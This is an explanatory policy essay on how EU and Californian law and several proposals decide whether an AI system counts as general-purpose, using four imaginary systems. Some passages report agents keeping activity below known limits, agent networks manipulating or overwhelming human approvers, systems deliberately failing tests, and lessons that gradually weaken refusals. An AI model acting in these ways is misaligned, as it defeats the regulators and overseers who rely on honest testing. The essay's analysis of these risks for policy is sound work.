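Alpöge deserves part of the credit because he guided the approach until near the end. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." A regulator who wanted to test Claude alone would have to separate Alpöge's contribution from the model's. Mathematics also wasn't a new domain for Claude. Although its developers couldn't supply the proof, they could give it a great deal of other mathematics and plenty of practice with a proof checker.

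The proof is weaker evidence about other domains. Even if System A's mathematics specialist were good enough to find the same proof, A would still be unable to read an organ manual. If a brilliant mathematics specialist is about as likely to find such a proof as a brilliant general learner, the proof does little to distinguish them, however impressive it is.

Mathematics also has unusual advantages. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a domain when the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Both conditions hold in mathematics, where a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail the check. There is no such check for a contract, and its faults may appear only when the parties go to court years later.

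Faisal reports the ARC Prize team's view that the proof and the games of ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities, namely finding a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. These abilities would be useful in almost any field, so there is some reason to expect success in one domain to carry over to others. But GPT-5.6 Sol's success in research mathematics did not carry over to the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI notes that the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, yet it scored 7.8% on the games. If the harness was to blame, as OpenAI believes, the model may have had the shared abilities but lacked the memory to use them.

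A developer could test this directly by giving the ten invented domains to two versions of a model, one from before its intensive training in mathematics and one from after. If the later version learned customs codes and weaving patterns faster, the mathematical training would have improved its general ability to learn. The earlier transfer experiments tested existing subjects, not the ability to learn new ones.

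### Removing a component or a block of training data

In the last test, the regulator turns off parts of a system to find which ones support each competence. If the regulator turns off A's contract-law model, A loses contract law and nothing else. C loses the same domain when its contract-law specialist is turned off, but its builder can replace the specialist. If the regulator also turns off the builder, C can no longer replace what it loses and is the same kind of system as A.

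Because B and D have no part labeled "contract law", the regulator would have to find the neurons most active on legal questions, disable them and test all 40 domains again. In the illustrative table, B falls below the pass mark in 12 domains and D in four, which suggests that B's competences share more of the network. However, disabling the neurons needed to read English would ruin every domain, even in a network with 40 otherwise separate skills. Repeating the test with legal and non-legal questions that use similar sentences would help detect this problem, because damage to basic reading should affect both.

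The regulator can also ask the developer to train the system again without one subject, such as organic chemistry. At first, all four systems fail chemistry. The informative part comes afterward, when the regulator hands each of them a chemistry textbook:

- A cannot use it, because it has no way to make a new specialist.
- B studies it and recovers most of what it lost.
- C builds a replacement and recovers more slowly.
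- D improves a little but stays below the pass mark until its developers train it again.

Retraining a leading model would be extremely expensive. Removing a subject from the training data can also leave related material in texts on other subjects, since a medical textbook, for example, contains a lot of organic chemistry. Using smaller versions of the model would make the experiment affordable, but a small network may share more or less between subjects than a large one does.

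A's makers could defeat the component-removal test by distilling their 40 specialists into a single network. A would then have no separate contract-law model to turn off, but it would be no better at learning. They could also keep a hidden duplicate of every specialist, so that turning one off had no effect. A regulator who can interact with the system only through a text box cannot run these tests.

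In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic performed a version of the removal test on parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognizable ideas. They then changed some of the features and observed the effect on the model's answers.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, it used many of the same features to represent smallness and oppositeness, along with others specific to each language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. A network with a separate set of rules for each language would not have responded this way.

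The model's arithmetic was less unified. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and found the last digit along another, using a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. That feature works like one entry in an addition table. It was also active in different kinds of text where the model had to add such numbers without being shown a sum, for example to work out the year in a journal citation. This use of one narrow rule for many purposes looks more like Thomson's picture, in which each test draws on many small shared elements, than like a single general ability or a separate skill for each domain.

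Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues say their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Also, a model that uses the same parts for French and Chinese doesn't necessarily use the same parts for contract law and organic chemistry. Zhou and colleagues found only a modest overlap in the most important neurons between different kinds of text. Even if a model shared many parts across domains, the regulator could find out whether it can learn something new with them only by giving it an unfamiliar domain.

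## How laws and policy proposals decide that a system is general

The European Union and California have both defined general AI models in law. Neither definition requires regulators to invent new domains or measure how quickly a system learns. Companies need to know their duties before they release a product, so lawmakers rely on facts that are easier to establish, such as how much computing power went into training. No definition is generally accepted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that The Future Society, an AI policy organization, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions in 2023 and found that they did not converge.

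### The EU's definitions and its compute test

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a "wide range of distinct tasks". The model must also be one that other companies can build into a variety of products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release.

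Article 3(66) separately defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or when integrated into other systems.

Most duties in this part of the Act fall on the company that provides the model. It must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These duties began in August 2025. The EU amended the Act a year later through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment postponed duties for high-risk systems and added two prohibited practices but did not roll back anything already in force.

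The Act sets no number for "significant" generality or a "wide range" of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer an indicative test with two conditions:

1. The developer used more than 10²³ operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, to train the model.
2. The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

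A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The European Commission chose the figure because it is typical for models of that size trained on large datasets. One of the Act's introductory recitals also treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general.

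A model that meets both conditions of the test is still not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality. For example, a model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category because transcription is a narrow task, even though its output is text and it may take more than 10²³ operations to train. A smaller model can also be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

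### A bundle with no general-purpose model inside

Suppose System A's developers used 10²² operations to train each of its 40 specialists, and System D's developers used the same total, 4 × 10²³, to train one network. Both systems generate text and pass the same 40 domains. D meets the Commission's test, with four times the required compute. A contains no general-purpose model, because each specialist was trained with only a tenth of the required compute and performs a narrow range of tasks.

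A isn't a general-purpose system either, although it serves 40 purposes, because Article 3(66) requires such a system to be based on a general-purpose model. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses could still apply to A, but no company would have a general-purpose provider's duties for it.

This result depends on how narrow the specialists are. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) counts a model limited to biology as general-purpose if it can solve chemical synthesis equations and write treatment plans. By that standard, a contract-law model that drafts leases, explains clauses and summarizes judgments might also qualify. One such specialist would make all of A a general-purpose system.

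The classification also depends on what counts as one model. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act doesn't define "AI model". If A's makers packed the router and the 40 specialists into one file, a court would have to decide whether the file held one model or 41.

Few real products are likely to fall into this gap today, because developers usually adapt specialists from a broad base model. If A's makers had done so, A would be based on a general-purpose model and probably count as a general-purpose system. Two products with equally narrow specialists and the same scores could therefore differ in legal status because only one product's specialists were adapted from a general-purpose model.

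### The Joint Research Centre's framework

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality and competence directly. They wrote the framework as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the group, also helped devise the generality formula based on task difficulty, but this framework combines scores in simpler ways.

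Burden and colleagues start from 14 mental abilities and keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, such as finding the relevant facts in a long document;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction, which includes generalizing from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The tester first specifies the model and any extra software it may use, and excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, which would rule out the speech transcriber. The tester then gives the model a set of questions. A language model has already used written rubrics to rate how much of each ability each question demands. An existing collection has more than 16,000 questions rated this way. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

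To measure one ability separately from the others, the tester discards questions that demand a higher level of any other ability. For example, a question about a lease might need comprehension at level 3 and reasoning at level 2. It can help measure comprehension but not reasoning, because a model might fail it by misreading the lease.

Burden and colleagues would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that about one person in ten could answer a level-1 question, one in 1,000 a level-3 question, and one in 100,000 a level-5 question. Testers couldn't recruit enough people to confirm the level-5 rate, so they would have to extrapolate from easier questions.

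The last step combines the four scores. Suppose a model scores 5 on three abilities and 1 on learning, and the pass mark is 4. The possible rules disagree:

| Rule | Result | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.0 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 3.3 | No |
| Harmonic mean | 2.5 | No |
| At least three of four abilities at 4 or more | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| All four abilities at 4 or more | 3 of 4 | No |

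The framework tests learning, but a regulator who chose the first or fourth rule could classify a model as general even though it learned very poorly. Burden and colleagues suggest that the ordinary average may be reasonable and mention the three-of-four rule as one possibility, but they leave the choice to the authorities.

The choice of average made little difference for the 15 language models they examined, because each model's abilities were fairly even. The pass mark mattered much more. These are five of the results:

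| Model | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

Burden and colleagues think a pass mark of 4.0 fits regulators' expectations and give GPT-4o as an example of a model that would pass. By their own averages, GPT-4o narrowly misses it, while a much smaller model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 passes. Llama 3.1 also misses it, although with 405 billion parameters it would exceed the Commission's compute figure after only about 41 billion tokens of training. The two methods can therefore classify the same model differently, though these models are old and current ones would probably pass easily.

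Burden and colleagues also argue that a tester should consider the system around a model as well as the model itself, because a search tool or a calculator can let a model do tasks it otherwise couldn't. They want the tester to specify these components in advance and keep them the same for every model, but they don't decide which ones to allow. That choice matters a great deal for A, because the contract-law model might pass if it can call on the router and the other 39 specialists, while each specialist tested alone will probably fail most questions outside its subject.

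### California's foundation models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

This definition depends on how developers made the model and what they or others could turn it into. Unlike the EU definition, it doesn't require the model to perform any task competently. A's specialists fail the first condition because each learned from material on one subject. D probably meets all three conditions because its developers can train it for further domains, but they might argue that they designed it for 40 particular subjects and not for generality.

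Few companies will need to have that argument. SB 53 regulates "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is 1,000 times the Commission's figure for a general-purpose model. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Almost any model that large today is a broad language model, so the compute threshold largely determines which models the law covers, and the definition of generality has little effect.

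### Four ways to identify distinct tasks

While the EU was still drafting its Act, a version from December 2022 described general-purpose systems as performing "generally applicable functions" and listed speech recognition among them. It could have covered the same transcription model that the Commission now excludes. In a survey, 45% of European start-ups said their products were general-purpose under the draft and another 13% weren't sure. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, responded with four ways to tell such systems from fixed-purpose ones:

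| Approach | What a regulator would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The number of distinct tasks a system can do | Someone has to write and update the list |
| Performance | How well it does them | Benchmarks may measure the wrong thing |
| Adaptability | How easily it takes on a new task | Some systems without a fixed purpose adapt poorly |
| Emergence | Whether new abilities appear as a system grows | Nobody can reliably predict them |

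The quantity approach resembles the imaginary regulator's domain count. Uuk and colleagues cite a proposal by Nicolas Moës of The Future Society to call a system general-purpose if, without substantial modification, it can foreseeably do a broad range of tasks from an official EU list, for example ten or more. A, B, C and D would all qualify if the list resembled the regulator's 50 domains.

The result would depend on how finely the list divided the work. O\*NET, an American database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements but only about 300 broader work activities. It lists recommending economic policies and advising on them as separate tasks. On a list this detailed, A's contract-law model might reach ten tasks by itself.

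The performance approach prevents a system from getting credit for tasks it does badly. A simple autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, but the report would be poor. Adaptability comes closer to what separates A from B. Uuk and colleagues suggest checking whether a system can do a new task after seeing few examples or none. They mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3. Although the game had one purpose, the model inside it was still broad, and players found prompts that gave them access to its other abilities.

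Emergence is the weakest of the four criteria. A regulator can't conclude that a system isn't general because it lacks an emergent ability, since the ability may not have appeared yet. Some apparent emergence also reflects differences in how models were trained for a test, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they gave every model the same training for it.

Uuk and colleagues propose that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold under any one of the four approaches. They also want to avoid burdening makers of narrow systems, but the proposal conflicts with that aim in A's case, because A passes on quantity alone. Requiring both quantity and adaptability would exclude A, but it would also give B's makers a reason to hide B's ability to learn. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers may deliberately fail such tests to avoid regulation.

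### Tasks that nobody trained the system to do

Gutierrez and Uuk had earlier worked with Aguirre and others on a definition that treats bundles differently. Under it, a system is general-purpose if it can do, or be adapted to do, many different tasks, including at least some for which it was "not intentionally and specifically trained". *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* explains that this wording separates the ability to do tasks a system wasn't trained for from the breadth that developers get by bundling fixed-purpose systems. Neither A nor a voice assistant with a separate model for each function would be general under this definition.

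The clause is harder to apply to a single network. A regulator would need training records to know which tasks the developers had in mind, and even those may not be enough. If a model's pretraining data included thousands of leases, its developers may still never have intended to train it in contract law. The word "some" is also easy to satisfy. In the earlier illustration, D passed one of ten invented domains, a customs code that resembled tax law. One such success might meet the definition, although D is a poor learner.

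Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, avoid a single dividing line. They were interested in how engineers build such systems, not in legislation, and they count any system that effectively performs a range of distinct tasks as general-purpose. They then divide these systems by what happens when new tasks arrive:

- A closed-world system has a fixed set of tasks, all known during training. If another task arrives, developers have to retrain the system.
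- An open-world system operates where unforeseen tasks may arise, and it uses what it already knows to adapt to them, often with little data.

System A is closed-world and system B is open-world. System C is open-world if its builder counts as part of it, because Triguero and colleagues list AI that designs other AI as one way to make a general-purpose system. But they note that such methods usually need plenty of data for each new task.

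D is harder to classify. Triguero and colleagues usually treat a network trained on several tasks at once as closed-world, because a new task normally means retraining the whole model. But they call foundation models inherently open-world, even when developers must fine-tune them for each new task. D's developers can add a domain using few resources, which looks more like fine-tuning than retraining. D is therefore open-world if adaptation by engineers counts, but not if the system has to adapt by itself.

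The words "be adapted" in the Gutierrez definition raise the same problem. Triguero and colleagues report that a later proposal deleted them because they were too broad. Fine-tuning can, for example, turn a small language model into a translation program that can't do much else.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre treats the ability to learn as part of generality. In his proposal, a system has strong generality only if it has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it to do, and has a significant ability to learn new ones.

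Aguirre's examples of systems with strong generality are GPT-4 and DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance. MuZero would pass none of the regulator's 50 domains. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so MuZero's generality lies more in the learning method than in any one trained network. Aguirre lists image generators among systems without strong generality, but the Commission treats the ability to turn text into images as a sign of a general-purpose model, and *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* includes Stable Diffusion and DALL-E among general-purpose systems.

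Aguirre doesn't regulate strictly on generality alone. He combines it with strong autonomy, the ability to carry out complex tasks of many steps without much human oversight, and strong intelligence, which means matching human experts at what the system does best. His risk tiers depend on how many of the three a system has:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
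| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case with guarantees, including a kill switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above a compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

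A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. The cap for RT-4 is 10²⁷ operations in training or 10²⁰ per second in use.

Suppose all four imaginary systems match human experts in their 40 domains, and A, B and D only answer questions. A then has strong intelligence but not strong generality, which puts it in RT-1. B has both, so it belongs in RT-2, and its developers would have to register it before training and get a safety case approved before release, even though it covers as many domains as A.

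C could be in any of three tiers. Its specialists alone would be in RT-1, like A's. With the builder included, C can learn new tasks, which gives it strong generality and moves it to RT-2. If the builder also works without much human oversight, a regulator could reasonably call C autonomous and place it in RT-3.

Aguirre's compute accounting also gives different results for A and D. For each output, he counts all the computation that contributed to it. The count for A's answer about a lease includes the training of the router and the contract-law model, but not of the other 39 specialists. If D's makers distilled it from 40 specialists, the count for every answer from D would include the training of all 40.

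The proposal is less clear about how liability would apply to bundles. Aguirre would hold developers strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. He would exempt narrow systems with a "fixed and quite limited scope" of tasks. A's scope is fixed, but 40 domains may not count as "quite limited", so A might be neither strongly general nor narrow enough for the exemption. Aguirre also recommends building powerful tools from components that are each far from AGI, and he accepts that such a composite could be highly general as a whole. Here he uses "general" more broadly than in his test for strong generality, which requires an ability to learn.

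### The four systems under each rule

The classifications below assume that each of A's specialists is narrow and has no general-purpose base model. "Uncertain" means that the wording of the law or proposal does not settle the case.

| Rule | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: contains a general-purpose model | No | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
| EU: is a general-purpose system | No | Yes | Uncertain | Probably |
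| Joint Research Centre framework | Uncertain | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| SB 53: contains a foundation model | No | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
| Moës: ten or more listed tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uuk and colleagues: any one approach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gutierrez clause on untrained tasks | No | Yes | Yes, with the builder | Uncertain |
| Triguero and colleagues | Closed-world | Open-world | Open-world, with the builder | Uncertain |
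| Aguirre: strong generality | Probably not | Yes | Yes, with the builder | Probably not |
| Aguirre: risk tier | RT-1 | RT-2 | RT-1 to RT-3 | RT-1 |

C's status under the two laws depends on how its builder works. If the builder runs on a large language model, C would probably contain a general-purpose model, and the whole product would then fall within the EU category. A builder that only searches for good settings for small models might not count as general-purpose, even though C would gain new domains just as quickly. Neither law's test considers how many domains a product can add after its release.

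D is probably general under the EU definition because it performs a wide range of tasks competently and exceeds the compute figure. The doubt is over what "significant generality" means. D has it if the term means only breadth, but if the term also includes the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, D might fall under the exception that excludes the speech transcriber. The Commission's example doesn't show which meaning is right, because a transcriber lacks both breadth and the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks.

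Lawmakers could remove much of this uncertainty by specifying whether software that builds new components counts as part of the system, and whether a system must adapt to new tasks by itself or may rely on its developers. The first rule would decide most of C's entries, and the second would help decide D's.

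## Which risks a breadth threshold reaches

Lawmakers need to know which harm a rule is meant to prevent before they can decide which systems it should treat as general. A breadth threshold may be intended to limit a system's coverage (what it can do now across all its domains), its learning (what it could learn to do after the test), or its combination (its ability to use several skills in one plan).

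| Property | Harms that depend on it | How well a domain count tracks it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Job losses, scams, advice for criminals | Fairly well, but it treats all domains as equally important |
| Learning | Dangerous abilities that appear after testing | Poorly, since B and D have the same count |
| Combination | Long harmful plans that no person coordinates | Poorly, since the test covers one domain at a time |

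### Job losses and misuse

If Systems A and B work equally well and cost the same, they threaten the same routine jobs in their 40 domains, even though only B can learn new domains.

Many jobs draw on more than one domain. Suppose each job needs two, chosen at random from the regulator's 50, and an employer can hand over the two parts separately. A system that just meets the threshold of 30 domains covers both parts of 435 out of 1,225 possible jobs, or 36%. One that passes 40 covers 780, or 64%, so a third more domains would expose almost 80% more jobs.

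The domain count is only a rough guide to job losses, because a domain with two million workers counts as much as one with two thousand. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

Misuse also depends largely on coverage. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre points out that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to design a chemical weapon, but would have trouble finding a team and persuading it to help. A capable AI system could remove that obstacle. Aguirre also expects impersonation, job losses and personalized manipulation to remain serious problems even if nobody builds AGI.

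A and B could help with the same crimes in their 40 domains, so a duty to prevent misuse should apply equally to both. But the worst misuse may need only one domain. A's organic-chemistry specialist would be just as dangerous if its makers sold it alone, even though its domain count would be 1.

### Abilities that appear after the test

Developers of large language models usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety tests rely on the freezing step. If a system keeps learning, a regulator's test results describe a version that customers may no longer be using.

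Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three ways in which a system can learn after release:

- It can use information from earlier in a session and lose it when the session ends.
- It can write notes to an external store and consult them in later sessions.
- It can change its own parameters in response to experience.

Chatbots already do the first two, and researchers are working on the third. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a coding system that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes good at breaking into computers as a side effect. An attacker could also deliberately steer what the system learns, for example with a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons that gradually weaken its refusals.

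A and D enter a new domain only when their developers build or train something, so a regulator could require a new test at each release. B and C can gain domains between releases. If B has 10,000 customers, each with a copy that learns separately, even a daily one-hour test of each copy would take 10,000 hours a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every change infeasible when systems adapt often and to each user. They propose letting a system learn in a controlled setting before release, to see what it might become, and then using monitors to forecast how each copy is likely to change.

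Repeating the original test may not be enough. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* reports a proof, supported by experiments, that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update.

Frozen systems can improve too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes gains from giving a model more computing power while it works, from adding tools and other software, and from access to restricted assets such as classified data. For example, Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software vulnerability. A customer might improve one of A's specialists in the same way. A would still pass 40 domains, but it could become much more dangerous in one of them.

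### Plans that use several competences

A large fraud might require someone to forge records, exploit a gap in tax law and win the trust of a bank employee. These steps affect one another, since the forged records have to fit the legal argument. On the earlier test of tasks that combine two domains, A and C each passed 15% of the tasks on the first day, while D passed 40% and B passed 70%.

Suppose a plan contains three such combinations, each independent of the others. A and C would each complete it 0.3% of the time (0.15³), D 6% of the time, and B 34% of the time. B would succeed about 100 times as often as A or C, although all four systems have the same domain count.

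A person can supply some of what A lacks. A criminal who understands the whole plan can ask each specialist for its part and check that the parts fit. Combination therefore matters most when the person is unskilled or when nobody supervises the system. A regulator mainly worried about skilled criminals should focus more on coverage.

### Dangers of a bundle with narrow parts

Drexler preferred services to a single powerful agent, but he did not think that narrow parts made the whole safe. One section of his report lists the risks that would remain. He doesn't classify them by coverage, learning and combination, but most fit one of the three fairly well:

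| Risk in Drexler's list | Example | Property it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Creation of dangerous agents | Development services build an autonomous agent that modifies itself | Learning |
| Help for bad actors | Criminals use ordinary services to do harm | Coverage |
| Disruptive uses | Useful services threaten jobs, privacy or military security | Coverage |
| Seductive and addictive uses | Software makes games more addictive or messages appealing but untrue | Coverage, often of a single domain |
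| Unintended agent-like behavior | Connected services begin to act as if they were pursuing a goal | Combination |

System C illustrates the first risk. Drexler says that comprehensive services could include building AGI agents whose goals conflict with people's. If C's builder were good enough, a customer could ask it for a copy of System B, and C's own specialists would remain just as narrow.

A threshold of 30 domains would miss an AI system that makes addictive games, because making one may take skill in only two or three domains. Drexler describes disruption as partly a conflict of interests, in which "one person's service may be another person's threat", and counting domains cannot determine whose interest should prevail.

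He also argues that services are preferable because they reduce the incentive to build risky agents and can help people detect and resist attacks. These are good reasons to treat A more leniently than an autonomous agent, but not to exempt it from every rule.

### General capability from cooperating agents

Drexler's last risk could involve more than one company. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a patchwork AGI.

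In their example, four agents produce a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The coordinator then turns the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

The wider argument is that the most powerful model is too expensive for many simple tasks, so customers have a reason to buy cheaper, specialized agents. Shared communication standards let these agents find and hire one another. As more agents join, the network can handle more kinds of work, until it can do the range of tasks that people can. This could happen gradually, or suddenly if someone releases a much better coordinator. Nobody would have to plan it, so there might be no developer to test the result before release.

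Suppose ten companies each sell an agent that passes five domains, with no overlap. Together the agents cover all 50 domains on the regulator's list, but each is 25 short of the 30-domain threshold.

Tomašev and colleagues propose regulating the exchanges between agents as well as the agents themselves, with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design of the market | An identity for each agent that is tied to its legal owner, and automatic halts when activity surges |
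| Minimum safety for each agent | A reliable way to stop it, and resistance to malicious instructions |
| Monitoring | A search for stable groups of agents whose joint ability suddenly rises |
| Outside regulation | Insurance, limits on concentrated power, and liability for a group of agents, as the law holds a firm liable |

The market would run inside a sandbox, a controlled environment with limits on what can enter or leave. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls a sandbox permeable if agents inside it can affect the human economy. A fully permeable sandbox that arose without a plan would be no different from agents taking part in the human economy.

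Such a market is valuable mostly for its effects outside it, but any channel to the outside can also let harm out. Tomašev and colleagues propose that people approve important actions, but they acknowledge that a capable network could overwhelm the approvers with requests or manipulate them. Whoever runs the central controls could also abuse them.

The patchwork argument is a hypothesis about a future network, and many of the proposed protections do not yet exist. Its economic premise is plausible, but if developers adapt the agents from broad base models, each agent might exceed the breadth threshold alone. Even then, counting each agent's domains would not measure what the network could do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents can pass safety tests individually and still fail together, and that these failures often appear only after many rounds of interaction.

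### Splitting a broad system into several products

A company could avoid the imaginary regulator's 30-domain threshold by splitting its system into two products that cover 20 domains each, if the regulator counts each product separately.

A's makers can put half of their specialists in each product at almost no cost. B's and D's makers can sell the same model twice, with filters that make each version refuse questions from the other's domains. If the rule counted what each model can do without its filters, they would have to train two networks. At the earlier costs of 20 units for a basic network and 0.5 for each domain, two networks with 20 domains each would cost 60 units, compared with 40 for the original.

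A breadth threshold that counts each model's domains therefore applies to B's makers but not A's, because no model in A passes more than one domain. A threshold that counts each product's domains applies to neither group if both split their products.

Splitting a 40-domain system into two products of 20 domains each reduces some risks, because neither product alone could handle the 400 of the 780 possible pairs of domains that have one domain in each product. But a customer who bought both would still have all 40 domains, and another company could sell a router to connect them. The threshold would then have changed who assembles the system, but not how many domains it covers.

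### Keeping a strong learner below the threshold

B's makers could also train it in only 25 domains and let customers teach it the rest. In the illustrative test, B learned six of ten new domains in a day. At the same success rate, it would learn 15 of the 25 missing domains and return to a count of 40.

This would leave the total at 40 units. At the earlier rates, the makers would spend 36.25 units, and customers would spend the remaining 3.75 on the other 15 domains. The rule would have delayed the last part of B's training until after the test.

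The method would be harder to use with a real language model, because the developer would have to filter the pretraining text heavily or train the model to refuse or fail. Many customers would also pay more for a product that already worked in their field, so the method is most attractive to a company whose customers want to train the system on their own material anyway.

Any fixed threshold creates a similar incentive. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below known limits, so they want monitors to use changing, hidden criteria, as financial auditors do. Such criteria may work for spotting suspicious transactions, but they are a poor way to decide which companies need a license, because companies have to know their duties before they build a product.

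### Counting whole deployed systems

The most direct response to splitting is to treat everything that customers use together as one system. A's 40 specialists would then count as one system, and so would two half-products joined by a router.

Such a test is expensive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assembling all the agents as users will run them and letting them interact in a controlled environment that resembles the real one. The regulator would have to repeat the test whenever a customer connected another product.

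The best objection is that a deployed system often has no clear edge. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) examines the boundary between models and systems. Under the EU's AI Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, but this does not settle where one system ends and the next begins. If a router maker connects agents from ten other companies, all 11 companies contribute to the result. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls this spread of responsibility the many-hands problem and criticizes the Act for relying on separate technical objects whose risks may change after release. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), no legal instrument requires anyone to classify the risks peculiar to compound systems.

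A regulator could instead count all of one company's products together. That would catch the simplest kind of splitting, but also a software company with 30 unrelated narrow tools that nobody uses together. Goemans and colleagues support some regulation of companies as a foundation for other measures. They warn that licensing can favor established companies and that internal safety rules can turn into paperwork. Neither measure helps much when people build systems from freely available models.

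### Adding a test on new domains

A regulator could keep the domain count for harms that depend on coverage and add the test on invented domains for harms that depend on learning. A version of B trained in 25 domains would face stricter rules because it passed in six of the ten invented domains, while A would not.

The regulator would have to pay for new domains in every round and for two weeks of testing, and companies would have to hand over the most capable versions of their systems.

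The test would still measure only how well a system learns from the test material. It would not predict what millions of users will teach the system or whether its safeguards will hold. The strongest objection is that companies can deliberately make a system learn badly, so the rule might mostly burden honest companies. Access to training records and the unfiltered model would make cheating harder but the test more intrusive.

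### Regulating computing power

Regulators can estimate training compute before a model exists and without a list of domains. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which brings additional duties. Such a rule could catch a strong learner with a low domain count if its training used enough compute.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines a much stricter regime, in which governments prohibit training above a limit but allow small runs and some in narrow, safe domains. Controlling training is far easier than controlling every later use, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while a few are enough to run it. Governments would have to track AI chips, gather large clusters into monitored data centers, restrict some research and verify one another's compliance. A reporting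 duty would be much less burdensome, but would also do less to prevent harm.

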